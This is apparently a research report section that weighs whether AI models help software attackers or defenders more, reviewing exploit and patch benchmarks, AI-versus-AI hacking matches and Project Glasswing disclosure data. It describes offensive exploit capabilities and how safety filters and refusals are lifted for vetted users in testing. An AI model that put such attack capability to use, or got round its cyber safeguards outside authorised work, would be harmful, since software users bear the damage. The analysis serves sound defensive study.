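The WeLiveSecurity writer imagines that discoveries will peak and then subside once AI has worked through the past thirty years of software. After that, he says, new discoveries would come only from improvements to the models. If the models keep improving, those discoveries could be as large a problem as the original ones.

### A smarter model, a better harness or more money

The count of discovered flaws can rise because the model understands code that its predecessor did not, because the harness covers more of the code or filters out more false alarms, or because the searchers paid for more runs. Only the first is a capability jump in the sense the objection requires, but all three bring more flaws within reach.

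| Comparison | Model | Harness | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Opus 4.6 and then Mythos Preview | New | Improved | 22, then 271 |
| Linux kernel, older GPT models before and after adding workflows | Same generation | Improved | About 300, then about 600 |
| Linux kernel, the same after training on known flaws | Retrained | Similar | About 600, then about 1,000 |
| Firefox, Mythos Preview and then GPT-6 Cyber | Another developer's | Different | 271, then 81 |

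The second row comes nearest to isolating one cause. The models were of the same generation before and after, so the doubling came from the improved workflows or from the additional computing they often use. Because such workflows can involve many more calls to the model, the effect of the harness is hard to separate from the effect of spending even here.

The Firefox comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, and Mozilla credits both. Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April* quotes the company as saying that the models became "a lot more capable" and that its engineers "dramatically improved" their techniques for steering them, running them at scale and filtering the results. Not every fix that month came from Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits "other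 AI models".

If AI search has diminishing returns anything like those of fuzzing, more spending alone probably doesn't explain the Firefox jump. Even if every doubling of the budget had added as many flaws as the whole Opus scan found, finding 271 more would have taken 12 doublings, or about 4,000 times the spending. This assumption favors the spending explanation, but it comes from fuzzing. AI search may give steadier returns, though the British break-in tests are only weak evidence of that.

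According to 何, Firefox's engineers now spend 27% of their time fixing security flaws, up from about 10% a year earlier. More fixing time raises the number of fixes even when the number of flaws that a model can find stays the same.

A cleaner experiment would cost little by the standards of this work. Mozilla could take the version of Firefox that Opus 4.6 scanned in February and search it again with both models, giving each the current harness and the same budget. If Opus 4.6 now found 200 of the flaws, the harness would explain most of the jump. If it found 40, the model would explain most of it. Running each model several times would show how much the results vary by chance. Engineers would also have to grade the findings without knowing which model produced them, since they might otherwise grade the newer model's findings more generously.

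Access rules apply to models, not to the software built around them. A laboratory can withhold a new model from attackers for six months, but it can't stop them from writing better software for the one they already have. If workflows alone can double the number of flaws an older model finds in the Linux kernel, as the Arizona State results suggest, then any patient attacker with a good programmer can close part of the defenders' lead without the new model. A plateau in model capabilities might not bring relief either, because people would go on improving the software, and for some time both sides would keep finding flaws that today's models overlook.

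## Controlled tests of the same AI in attack and defense

Discovery records show what defenders found, but not what an attacker with the same model would have done with the same code. Researchers can test this by having one AI model both exploit and fix the same flaws, and scoring it on each task. In 2025, several models were better at fixing a flaw that someone had described to them than at exploiting it. In the best comparison of two successive models, the newer one was much better at attack but hardly better at repair. Both results depend heavily on what the testers counted as a successful fix.

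### What a fair test would need

A fair test would give both sides the same model and the same budget of time and money. Both would work on the same flaws, preferably unpublished ones, since a model may have been trained on published exploits or fixes. They would compete live, so that the attacker could probe each new patch and the defender could respond. The defender would also have to keep the service running, since it could otherwise block attacks by shutting the service down.

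Scores depend as much on how a test defines success as on its setup. A test might count crashing a program as a successful attack or require taking over the machine, and it might accept a repair that stops one known exploit or require one that stops every variation. An attack score of 60% and a repair score of 50% therefore don't by themselves show that attacking is easier. Developers also train models to refuse some attack requests, which lowers attack scores even if the model is able to carry out the attacks.

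None of the experiments below meets all of these conditions.

### Attacking and repairing the same flaws

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight AI agents, each a model with its harness, on 25 real software systems with a total of 40 flaws for which organizations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. In the Detect task, the agent had to find a flaw without hints and prove it with a working exploit. In the Exploit task, it received a report of a flaw and had to exploit it. In the Patch task, it received the details of the flaw and had to fix it while still passing tests of the system's normal functions. Agents had up to three attempts at each task.

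| Model | Harness | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Researchers' own | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| o3 | Codex CLI | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| o3 | Researchers' own | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 30 points better at patching than at exploiting in Claude Code, but 7.5 points worse in Zhang and colleagues' own harness. They suggest that Claude Code and Codex CLI help with patching because they were designed for programmers and include file-editing tools. Refusals also affected the results, since o3 declined 14.1% of the time in Codex CLI.

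The high patch scores leave out the defender's hardest job, finding the flaw, because the agents already knew about it. When agents had to find flaws themselves, the best one succeeded 12.5% of the time. Each patch also had to stop only one exploit. The eight agents' patches were worth a total of $69,508 and their detections $9,700, counting a flaw once for each agent that handled it. The researchers didn't estimate the dollar value of the harm the exploits could do, so these totals can't be used to compare attack with defense.

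*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a matched test. It tested three agents on 209 publicly known memory errors, the same type of flaw as the oversized picture in the browser example, with identical crash information in both roles. An attack succeeded if the agent's input reproduced the visible signs of the flaw, and a repair succeeded if the patched program compiled and the signs disappeared. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 167 and 120. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did better at repair, with 161 attacks and 175 repairs, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

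The standard for success was low for both attack and defense. The attacker only had to trigger the flaw, not take control of anything, and a patch could pass even if it stopped the crash by breaking a feature.

The same researchers applied a stricter test in five environments built around flaws with no published solution, including some they had reported privately that the makers had not yet patched. A repair also had to preserve the program's normal functions. They scored seven agents from 0 to 1 with partial credit. Repair scored higher than attack in two environments (0.50 against 0.33, and 0.38 against 0.32) and lower in the other three, including two where no agent earned any credit for repair. On average, attack scored 0.16 higher. In a separate set of cryptographic tasks, repair scored higher in both environments.

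The averages hide large differences between agents. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 at attack and 0.22 at repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 and 0.23. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 0.59 at attack, almost the same as Opus 5, so withholding Opus 5 from attackers would have done very little to limit their performance on these tasks. Five environments are too few to generalize from, and the researchers chose them from their own areas of expertise.

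After a defender had stopped the first exploit, another exploit still worked in 92 of 524 testing periods (18%), each a stretch in which the code did not change. Some of these periods covered unfinished work and many were related, so 18% is not a failure rate for finished patches. The result does suggest that a test with a single exploit, like the one in BountyBench, overstates how well agents repair software.

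OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests AI agents on finding, fixing and exploiting flaws in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money automatically. It contains about 120 serious flaws, most of them from public code-auditing competitions. To succeed at exploitation, an agent has to drain funds from a contract on a private test blockchain. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws and fixed 41.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent at detection, found 45.6%.

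The attack lead of about 30 points is less certain than it looks. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) points out that the exploit score covers only a selected subset of the flaws, so the two percentages describe different sets. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the data and reported that at least four flaws labeled high severity are not exploitable in practice.

Peng and colleagues also tested agents on 22 real thefts that took place after developers had released the models, so no model could have read about them in training. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but none of 110 attempts at a complete, profitable attack succeeded. Agents had to do more than in EVMbench, including gathering the state of the blockchain and preparing the tokens for the attack. EVMbench's high exploit scores may therefore be partly due to familiar flaws and a prepared setting.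 Two of the three researchers worked at BlockSec, a security company, and such firms benefit from their conclusion that human auditors are still necessary, although the researchers published their data. They did not test repair, so their results don't show whether defenders would have done better.

### Matches against a live opponent

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between two teams of AI agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4. Each team had a copy of the same vulnerable computer, which one of its agents defended while the other attacked the opponent's copy. The defending agent could log in with full control, and the attacking agent knew only a network address. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and a team lost points whenever its services went down.

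The result changes with the definition of a successful defense. In the table, each percentage is a share of the 46 computers.

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patched and kept all services available | 23.9% |
| Defender patched, kept all services available and let nobody in | 15.2% |

Patching succeeded more often than breaking in, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. The defending agents' lead disappeared when they also had to keep their services running, partly because they often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

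The stricter results are consistent with near-parity, which is how Balassone and colleagues read them, but there were so few matches that they are also consistent with a clear lead for the attacker. Under the strictest definition, the plausible range runs from defense ahead by about 4 points to attack ahead by about 30. On 26 of the 46 computers, the attacker failed to get in and the defender failed to meet the strictest standard. The time limit probably held back attacks that need several steps, and people sometimes stepped in to redirect the agents. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the agent software.

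*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports similar matches on ten machines, in which models succeeded 20% to 40% of the time and did worse at defense than at attack. Different models played against each other, so the results don't separate a model's general strength from its relative skill at attack and defense.

The largest competition of this kind tested only defense. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defense research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built systems to find and patch flaws in real open-source software. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), teams could not intervene after deploying their systems, and each had a fixed budget for AI models and computing. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to it, which is what a company would have AI check before a release. DARPA announced that the finalists together found 54 of the flaws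 that the organizers had planted and patched 43 of them.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge the largest competition to date for autonomous systems that find and repair flaws. But nobody attacked the patched programs, so the competition can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same AI. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) was closer to a fair test of attack against defense, because according to *ATLANTIS* (2025) its machines found, exploited and patched flaws. But those machines predated today's AI models and worked on simplified programs.

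### Tests of one side only

Many of the best-known benchmarks cover only attack. In CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, an agent gets a description of a known flaw and the program's code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with such an input and must write a complete exploit that runs the attacker's own instructions. The benchmark's 898 real flaws come from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The agents had two hours per flaw. The table shows how many flaws they exploited with standard protections off, and how many of those exploits still worked with protections on.

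| Model | Protections off | Protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |

These figures come from special-access programs in which the developers turned off their safety filters. With OpenAI's filters on, every attempt by GPT-5.5 failed. An OpenAI model's low attack score in another experiment may therefore be partly due to its filters.

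With six hours instead of two, Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits, while Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress within the first half hour. This fits Sanfilippo's argument that a model's intelligence limits how much extra spending helps. It also shows that the same extra search time helps the side with the stronger model more.

Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. This test was also one-sided because, as Mosk (2026) notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, the networks had no active defenders. It shows that the model can carry out a long attack when nobody resists, but not how often a defender with the same model would have noticed the intruder during the attack.

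On the defense side, *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven agents on 250 programs into which the researchers had inserted new flaws. The agents did not know what kind of flaw to look for, where it was or how many places it affected. They had an hour to find and repair everything without breaking the program. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67% of attempts at an average cost of $1.85, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 58% at $0.04. Equal access to the best model may matter less to a small software maker than access to a cheap one that is nearly as good. The three leading agents together solved 226 tasks, while the best one alone solved 198, which supports the earlier point that a company gains by running more than one model.

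Even accurate scores from separate attack and defense tests aren't enough to determine which side wins. Suppose a program has ten flaws, the defender has a 67% chance of repairing each one, and the attacker has a 17% chance of exploiting each one that remains. These are roughly the best scores in CWE-bench and ExploitGym. About three flaws remain, and the attacker has nearly an even chance of exploiting at least one. With standard protections on, the best exploit score was 5%, which lowers that chance to about one in six. This is only a rough guide because it assumes that the attacker has found all the flaws and that success on one doesn't affect success on another. But it shows how a defender can remain vulnerable even with a repair score four times as high as the attack score.

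### Attack and repair scores across model generations

The objection about rising capability depends more on how scores change from one model to the next than on how high they are. If each new model improved at repair as much as at attack, the balance would stay about the same. Few experiments have tested successive models from one developer, and even fewer have tested them in both attack and defense.

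| Test | Older and newer model | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heldt and colleagues, 209 known memory flaws | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 | 77% → 96% | 84% → 85% |
| Heldt and colleagues, five unpublished environments | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | 0.13 → 0.12 | 0.23 → 0.28 |
| EVMbench | GPT-5, GPT-5.3-Codex | 33% → 71% | Unknown → 42% |
| ExploitGym, protections off | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 6% → 13% | Not tested |
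| ExploitGym, protections off | Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | 2% → 17% | Not tested |
| UK simulated network attack, average steps out of 32 | Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | 16 → 22 | Not tested |

The first row is the strongest evidence because both models were tested on the same flaws with the same harness. A 7-point lead for repair became an 11-point lead for attack, a shift of about 18 points (plausible range 9 to 26) that is too large to put down to chance. But the test covers only one pair of models from one developer, and the flaws were already public. GPT-5.5's attack score is also so close to 100% that the gap can hardly widen on this test, however capable later models are.

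In the second row, by contrast, repair's lead grows slightly. This evidence is much weaker because GPT-6 Sol had only 17 scored attacks and 18 comparable repairs, and it ran through OpenAI's cyber-access program. The researchers also told the repairing agents to review their work, which may have raised their scores.

The remaining rows show attack scores rising quickly, but without repair scores for both models, they can't show whether the gap grew. In its announcement, OpenAI reports EVMbench attack scores for both models but no repair score for GPT-5. Newer models don't always score higher at attack. Opus 4.7 exploited fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 in ExploitGym because it often gave up early after judging that a flaw was not exploitable.

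BountyBench and the 2025 matches can't show how the balance changes as models improve, since each tested models from a single period. Their tasks also differed too much from those in the 2026 tests to treat the apparent swing from defense to attack as real. The step probabilities in the race model by Landolt and colleagues swing the same way, but they are based on similar test results, so they aren't independent evidence. Repeating the 2025 matches with three or four successive models, longer time limits and the same penalty for downtime would answer the question far better than any published test has.

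### Why a working attack is easier to recognize

Attack scores may rise quickly because an attacker knows at once whether an attack worked. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call offensive success "self-certifying" because a stolen secret or a crashed program proves it. By contrast, a patch that blocks one exploit may still leave a variant open or disable the feature it was meant to protect. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for why agents did best at exploitation on EVMbench. They could keep trying until they had drained the funds, while in detection they sometimes stopped after finding one problem.

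CWE-bench shows how this limits a defender who tries several times. Opus 5.5 repaired 132 of the 250 programs on all four attempts, 66 on only some and 52 on none. Counting any program it repaired at least once raises its score from 67% to 79%. But for those 66 programs, only the researchers' hidden checks could separate the good patches from the bad. A company with four candidate patches and no such checks would not know which to release, whereas a criminal group with four candidate exploits can try them all.

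Easy checking may also speed up training. Developers can train a model by trial and error on any task a computer can score, and a computer can score a break-in more reliably than a fix. This is a plausible cause of the jump from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.5, but no experiment has separated it from other possible causes, such as a better understanding of code.

Ease of checking can't explain every result. Exploits in ExploitGym are as easy to check as any attack, yet Opus 4.6 succeeded on only 15 of 898 tasks. Task difficulty also matters, and writing a small fix for a known flaw is often easier than building an exploit for it. In BountyBench, agents with coding tools were good at repairing flaws described to them well before any model could build many full exploits. In the available scores, repair improved less than exploitation when a better model arrived, but it was not the last skill to appear.

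Defenders can gain some of the attacker's advantage by using exploits themselves. A working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real, which spares engineers from chasing false alarms, and a company can have an attacking agent test its patch before release. This would catch failures like the 92 cases in which a further exploit worked, but not a patch that stops every attack and also breaks something for legitimate users. Catching that requires good tests of what the program is supposed to do, and old or poorly maintained software often has few.

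## Project Glasswing and the 2026 record of patches and attacks

Controlled tests leave out much of what slows a real company down, such as sorting through reports, scheduling releases and waiting for customers to install updates. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large organizations a model that was far better at finding flaws than anything on the market, and withheld it from everyone else. The firms with access disclosed about twice as many flaws as they otherwise would have, and researchers have found no sign that attackers made much use of the extra ones. Because the attackers didn't have the model, as far as anyone knows, the episode is good evidence about the effect of a head start but only indirect evidence about equal access.

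### Who got the model

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. They could use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own products and open-source software for vulnerabilities. More than 40 other organizations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and said it did not plan to release the model generally. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks, so the model's effects begin to show in March.

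IBM joined Project Glasswing on May 19. On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health services, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

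Firms controlled from China or Russia could never join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' software, often for rewards called bug bounties, also had only public models, which were clearly weaker than Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, a test of building working exploits, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation scored Mythos Preview at 57.2, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model.

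### What thirteen firms disclosed

Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used this unequal access to estimate what the model added. Mosk compared the twelve launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026, counting each firm's publicly disclosed flaws every month. His method, difference in differences, asks how much more the counts of firms with access grew than the counts of firms without it:

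log(1 + N) = firm's usual level + month's usual level + β × access

N is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month. Taking logarithms compares firms by proportional growth, which is sensible when a Glasswing firm discloses many times as many flaws as a typical Chinese firm. The estimate of β was 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, access raised disclosures by about 120%, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29. The plausible range is wide, from about 45% to about 230%, because only 13 firms were in the program.

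The Chinese firms are a useful comparison because none of them could have had the model, and many make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems. But they are much smaller and disclose flaws under state rules. If the Chinese authorities had started holding back disclosures in April, the model's effect would look larger than it was. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese disclosures rose from 157 a month to 193, and a test that set the launch date a year earlier showed no effect.

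Two of Mosk's other checks give smaller estimates. In one, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 40% relative to those of 26 large firms outside China. That comparison stops in May, before the program expanded and the largest increases occurred, and some of the 26 may have been among the organizations that Anthropic did not name. In the other check, Mosk allowed for a separate shift in February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to the public but not to Chinese firms. The estimated effect of Mythos Preview then falls to about 63%, and the February shift accounts for a rise of about 57%. Some of that rise must be due to Mythos, since partners were already using it in March. Still, the 120% estimate probably includes some of the effect of a publicly available model.

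Mosk also gives average monthly counts for individual firms:

| Firm | Status at launch | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Partner | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google | Partner | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple | Partner | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation | Partner | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle | Not a named partner | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Intel | Not a named partner | 26 | 13 | 18 |
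| Huawei | Excluded | 19 | 16 | 12 |

By the summer, Microsoft was disclosing six times as many flaws as before the launch. The Linux Foundation's number hardly changed, so access alone didn't guarantee an increase. Oracle, which wasn't a named partner, had the steepest rise in the table. It may have joined later, been an unnamed early member, or used other models. Firms can also change how they count flaws, as Mozilla's changes to its bulletins showed.

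High-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier number, and flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network without a password roughly doubled. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may see a file, rose about as much as memory errors, which AI finds easily because a crash confirms them.

The firms were also not simply clearing out old reports. The median time between reserving a flaw's public identifier and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change.

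Flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32, the most direct evidence that the firms were finding flaws with the model. But reports from outsiders also rose, from about 18 a month to 54, a larger absolute increase. Most of that increase came from people and teams with no credits in 2024. Some may have worked for Anthropic or another partner and used Mythos Preview on a different firm's code. Others presumably used public models, in which case part of the increase happened without privileged access.

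### Repair kept pace, from a slow start

Mosk tested whether a firm takes longer to fix each flaw when it suddenly finds twice as many. The test used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' finds to software makers and records when it does so. The Glasswing firms did not slow down relative to other firms in fixing these flaws, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, also passed on fixes for Glasswing flaws as quickly as before, with a median of one day.

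This is encouraging for the fifth premise of the defenders' argument, that fixes reach users in time, but it is better evidence that patching was steady than that it was fast. Before the launch, the firms typically took about 110 days to fix a flaw that the Zero Day Initiative reported, and they fixed only 28% within 90 days. An attacker who found such a flaw on the day of the report would typically have had more than three months to use it.

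The measure also covers only flaws that firms have fixed and disclosed, so any backlog of flaws awaiting a fix or disclosure would not appear in Mosk's data. His estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, while Anthropic had reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so.

### Where the outside researchers went

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers without that specialization would have, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They were no more likely to stop reporting flaws altogether.

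If this pattern is real, smaller firms benefited from a model they could not use, because skilled researchers moved on to their software. But the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Researchers who had mostly worked on Glasswing code found about one fewer flaw there every two years, and their finds were already falling during 2025. Mosk has no data on where criminals search, but a criminal group that finds browsers getting harder to attack has the same reason as the researchers to try other software.

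### Exploited flaws: a smaller share of a larger number

Mosk found that before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Afterwards, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The share of flaws that attackers were already exploiting at disclosure fell by about 70%.

Both before and after the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, so these figures don't show that the model prevented two thirds of attacks.

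Suppose a firm discloses 100 flaws a month and attackers exploit two. A new model then helps the firm find 200 more that no attacker knows about. The exploited share drops from 2% to 0.67%, but customers still face the same two attacks. Mosk calls this dilution. Dilution is almost built into the way the model works, because flaws found by scanning code have usually not been exploited, whereas many zero-days become public only when somebody notices an attack.

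Dilution may not fully explain the drop in the exploited share. In the comparison with large firms outside China, total disclosures rose by about two thirds, which alone would cut the share by 40%, but the share exploited within three months fell by about two thirds. The rest of the drop would have to come from fewer exploited flaws. Mosk estimates that their number fell by about a third, but exploitation is so rare that the plausible range runs from a 68% fall to a 38% rise. He treats even the drop in the share as suggestive rather than established.

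The falling share does show that attackers mostly weren't using the additional flaws before disclosure and didn't start exploiting many of them afterward. That is reassuring, given the risk of patch diffing. Public exploit code for the Glasswing firms' flaws rose by about two thirds, in step with disclosures, and a standard scoring system rated the new flaws as likely to be exploited as the old ones. Attackers therefore had more material but apparently no more capacity to use it. This fits the earlier observation that there are already more flaws than attackers can exploit, but they could exploit more if exploits became easier to build.

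It is harder to tell whether patch diffing increased. For flaws that attackers began to exploit only after disclosure, the plausible change ranges from a fall of nearly 80% to almost a tripling. Only five of the Glasswing flaws from the months after the launch were in this group, too few to judge whether attackers had become faster.

In the older data, the time from disclosure to exploitation is hard to interpret. Among flaws disclosed between January 2024 and March 2026 that attackers exploited at some point, the median delay was zero days for the Glasswing firms, 6 days for the other large firms and 175 days for the Chinese firms. The Glasswing median is zero because attackers were already using 57% of those firms' exploited flaws at disclosure. The Chinese median is probably long more because detection was slow than because attackers waited, since the exploited flaws were mostly in routers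 and cameras that few security teams watch. All the exploitation dates record when somebody publicly reported an attack, not when it began.

Pre-emption, in which firms remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have found, would matter most for defenders. If it were happening, the number of zero-days in the firms' products should fall, but so far it has not. Mosk gives a good reason for patience: attackers had probably developed, before the launch, most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The 13 firms together have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would take time to show.

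### A head start is a different experiment

Mosk compares defenders who had a better model with defenders who did not. Attackers presumably lacked that model throughout, so it is no surprise that they weren't using the flaws it had made possible to find. With equal access, attackers would have started searching the same code in the same week as defenders.

The study therefore supports one half of the objection, that a capability jump exposes many flaws that earlier models missed. It also supports the value of going first, which is up to 24 weeks of head start in the race models. It cannot show whether defenders win when both sides start together. It also ends at the release of a fix, and Mosk says he does not observe whether or when users install it.

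Some of what he measured would carry over to equal access. Repair times depend on engineers and release schedules, which don't change when attackers get a new tool. The most useful figure from Glasswing is therefore the number of flaws defenders had found but not yet fixed, because those flaws would be open to attack if access became equal on the day of the count.

### Found and not yet fixed

Anthropic published such a count for open-source software six weeks into the program. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22, it reported these numbers for more than 1,000 projects that it had scanned with Mythos Preview:

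| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic reported some flaws without checking them first because maintainers asked it to, so the stages don't fully overlap. About 62% of the checked flaws were confirmed as serious. At that rate, the 6,202 candidates would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws, of which maintainers had patched about 2%. An attacker who received Mythos Preview on May 22 could have searched for the other 98%.

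Anthropic gave sensible reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the usual 90-day disclosure window, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and people also had to reproduce each finding and write it up. Companies that own their code can move faster. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own software using Opus 4.7, a public model.

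In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. He also denied that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. The ExploitBench scores are evidence against his view when it comes to building exploits, but not necessarily finding flaws. The Arizona State students used older models to find more Linux flaws than the published total for Mythos.

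Patching still lagged behind discovery in the autumn. Anthropic's survey of partners counted 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and its own scans of open-source code found another 5,500 by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that the partner data came from only 33 organizations and that just over 9,300 patches had been made so far, equal to about 7% of the flaws. That figure probably understates the repairs, because one patch can fix several flaws and a bank that fixes its own website has no reason to announce it. Nobody outside the program has checked these totals.

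The security company VulnCheck has tried to check the open-source part, using a ledger that Anthropic updates in occasional batches. Its comparison appears in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026):

| Ledger entries | September 8 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings with a public entry | 2,736 | 7,349 |
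| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

VulnCheck reads these figures, nearly 12,000 new findings and 15 more fixes in two months, as a failure. It sells information about vulnerabilities and has an interest in being the better source, but anyone can look up the ledger. The total includes findings of every severity, many of them unchecked, so dividing the 217 fixes by the 37,966 findings exaggerates the problem. The ledger also undercounts fixes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched while the ledger listed 202. VulnCheck has traced 442 public identifiers to Anthropic's work. Even if maintainers have fixed all of those, that is about 6% of the findings with a public entry.

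The quality of the findings is also in dispute. Among findings that the ledger lists with severity ratings from both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. Curl's developers rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service, confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to judge nine. That fits the earlier impression that curl is running out of serious flaws and shows how much checking falls on maintainers.

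Duplicates make up 23% of the public entries. If they are flaws that somebody else reported first, as VulnCheck assumes, then others were finding many of the same flaws within months. Herr and colleagues found a 13% rediscovery rate for human researchers, but the comparison is loose because the ledger may also count flaws that Anthropic's own scans logged twice. Attackers can probably find the same flaws that other defenders can, so a head start loses value while findings wait in a queue, even if no attacker ever gets Mythos Preview.

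VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited 2 of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic, or about 0.5%. In Mosk's data, attackers exploit about 1% of all disclosed flaws within three months, which would come to four or five out of 442. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### From a released fix to an installed one

One case outside Mosk's data is a flaw in the Linux kernel. A researcher at Anthropic reported that an attacker could reach it over the network without logging in, and Claude had written a working exploit that gave full control of some servers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that kernel developers released the fix in mid-October. On October 31, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the most widely used Linux distributions, were still working on theirs. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins counted about 2.1 million servers that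 accept the type of connection involved, and saw scanning that seemed aimed at finding the flaw. By early November, nobody had reported mass exploitation.

Mosk's median delay of one day for Linux distributions is consistent with this case, because a median doesn't show how long the slowest fixes took. Before the launch, the distributions took more than 30 days to fix about a fifth of the Glasswing flaws. In the meantime, administrators could protect themselves by switching off the affected feature if they had heard about it.

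### After comparable models spread

The record barely reaches the point at which attackers could get models as good as Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute judged that leading Chinese open-weight models perform on cyber tasks like US models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between August and early November. Mosk's comparison with large firms outside China covers flaws disclosed up to the end of May and follows each for three months, to the end of August. Nearly all of his evidence on attacks therefore comes from the head start.

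Wider release by the leading laboratories has not meant equal access either. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger program with three levels of approval. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its public models block most cyber work and that vetted organizations can apply for fewer blocks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how the company tested the effect by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack exercises, five times each. For an ordinary customer, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the first level of approval, which covers defensive work such as analyzing malware, the safeguards stopped 46 attempts and four succeeded. At the second, which allows authorized simulated attacks, the safeguards stopped none and 34 succeeded.

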